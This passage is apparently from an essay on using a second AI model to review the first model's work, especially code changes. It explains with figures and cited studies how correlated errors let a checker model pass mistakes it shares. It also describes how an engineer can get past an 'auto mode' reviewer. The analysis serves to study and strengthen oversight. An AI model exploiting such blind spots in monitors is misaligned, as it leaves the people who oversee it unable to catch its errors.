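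These figures don't measure dependence, because they leave out how often the second model is wrong when the first is. Suppose the second model answers each question from scratch and objects whenever its answer differs. It then lets a mistake through only if it makes the same one. If it is wrong on 20% of the questions that the first gets wrong, and picks the same wrong answer 60% of the time, it lets through 12% of the first model's mistakes. If the same questions tend to be hard for both models, so that the second is wrong on half of those the first gets wrong, it lets through 30%. If the second model instead chose at random among the wrong answers, these figures would fall to about 7% and 17%.

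Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models overrated those less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever it was mistaken itself. A company that uses an older, cheaper model to check a better one should therefore expect the checker to reject a lot of correct work. The study used multiple-choice questions and models available by early 2025, so its percentages may not apply to current models reviewing code. But it also found that more accurate models share more errors, which is a reason to doubt that models' errors will become independent just because the models improve.

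*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a more recent study, had 45 expert scientists judge reviews of scientific papers. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. This suggests that a second AI adds less to the first than a person would, although overlap isn't always bad, since two good reviewers should both notice a glaring fault. The AI reviewers were also useful to people, because 81.8% of the criticisms that only AI reviewers raised were correct.

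For code, a person and an AI may therefore make a better pair than two AIs, provided the person still reads the change, which automation bias makes uncertain. At the company studied by He and colleagues, human review became thinner as AI review spread, although the growing workload alone may explain this.

A company that uses two models can make their judgments less dependent by choosing models from different developers and giving the second one different evidence. A second model that read Amazon's outdated wiki would probably have endorsed the first one's advice, but one that ran the change on a test copy of the system might have detected the failure. The company can also measure the remaining dependence more easily than it could with people, by testing both models on thousands of known faults and counting how many both miss. It should use faults from its own records, since public examples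 may be in the models' training data.

None of this protects against a dishonest engineer who controls the reviewer. Auto mode has a category of actions it should never approve, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside site, but a user can leave the mode or run the command by hand. An administrator can make auto mode the default for an organisation, but that only sets the mode in which sessions start. To stop a dishonest engineer, the organisation has to deny them the access needed to act alone.
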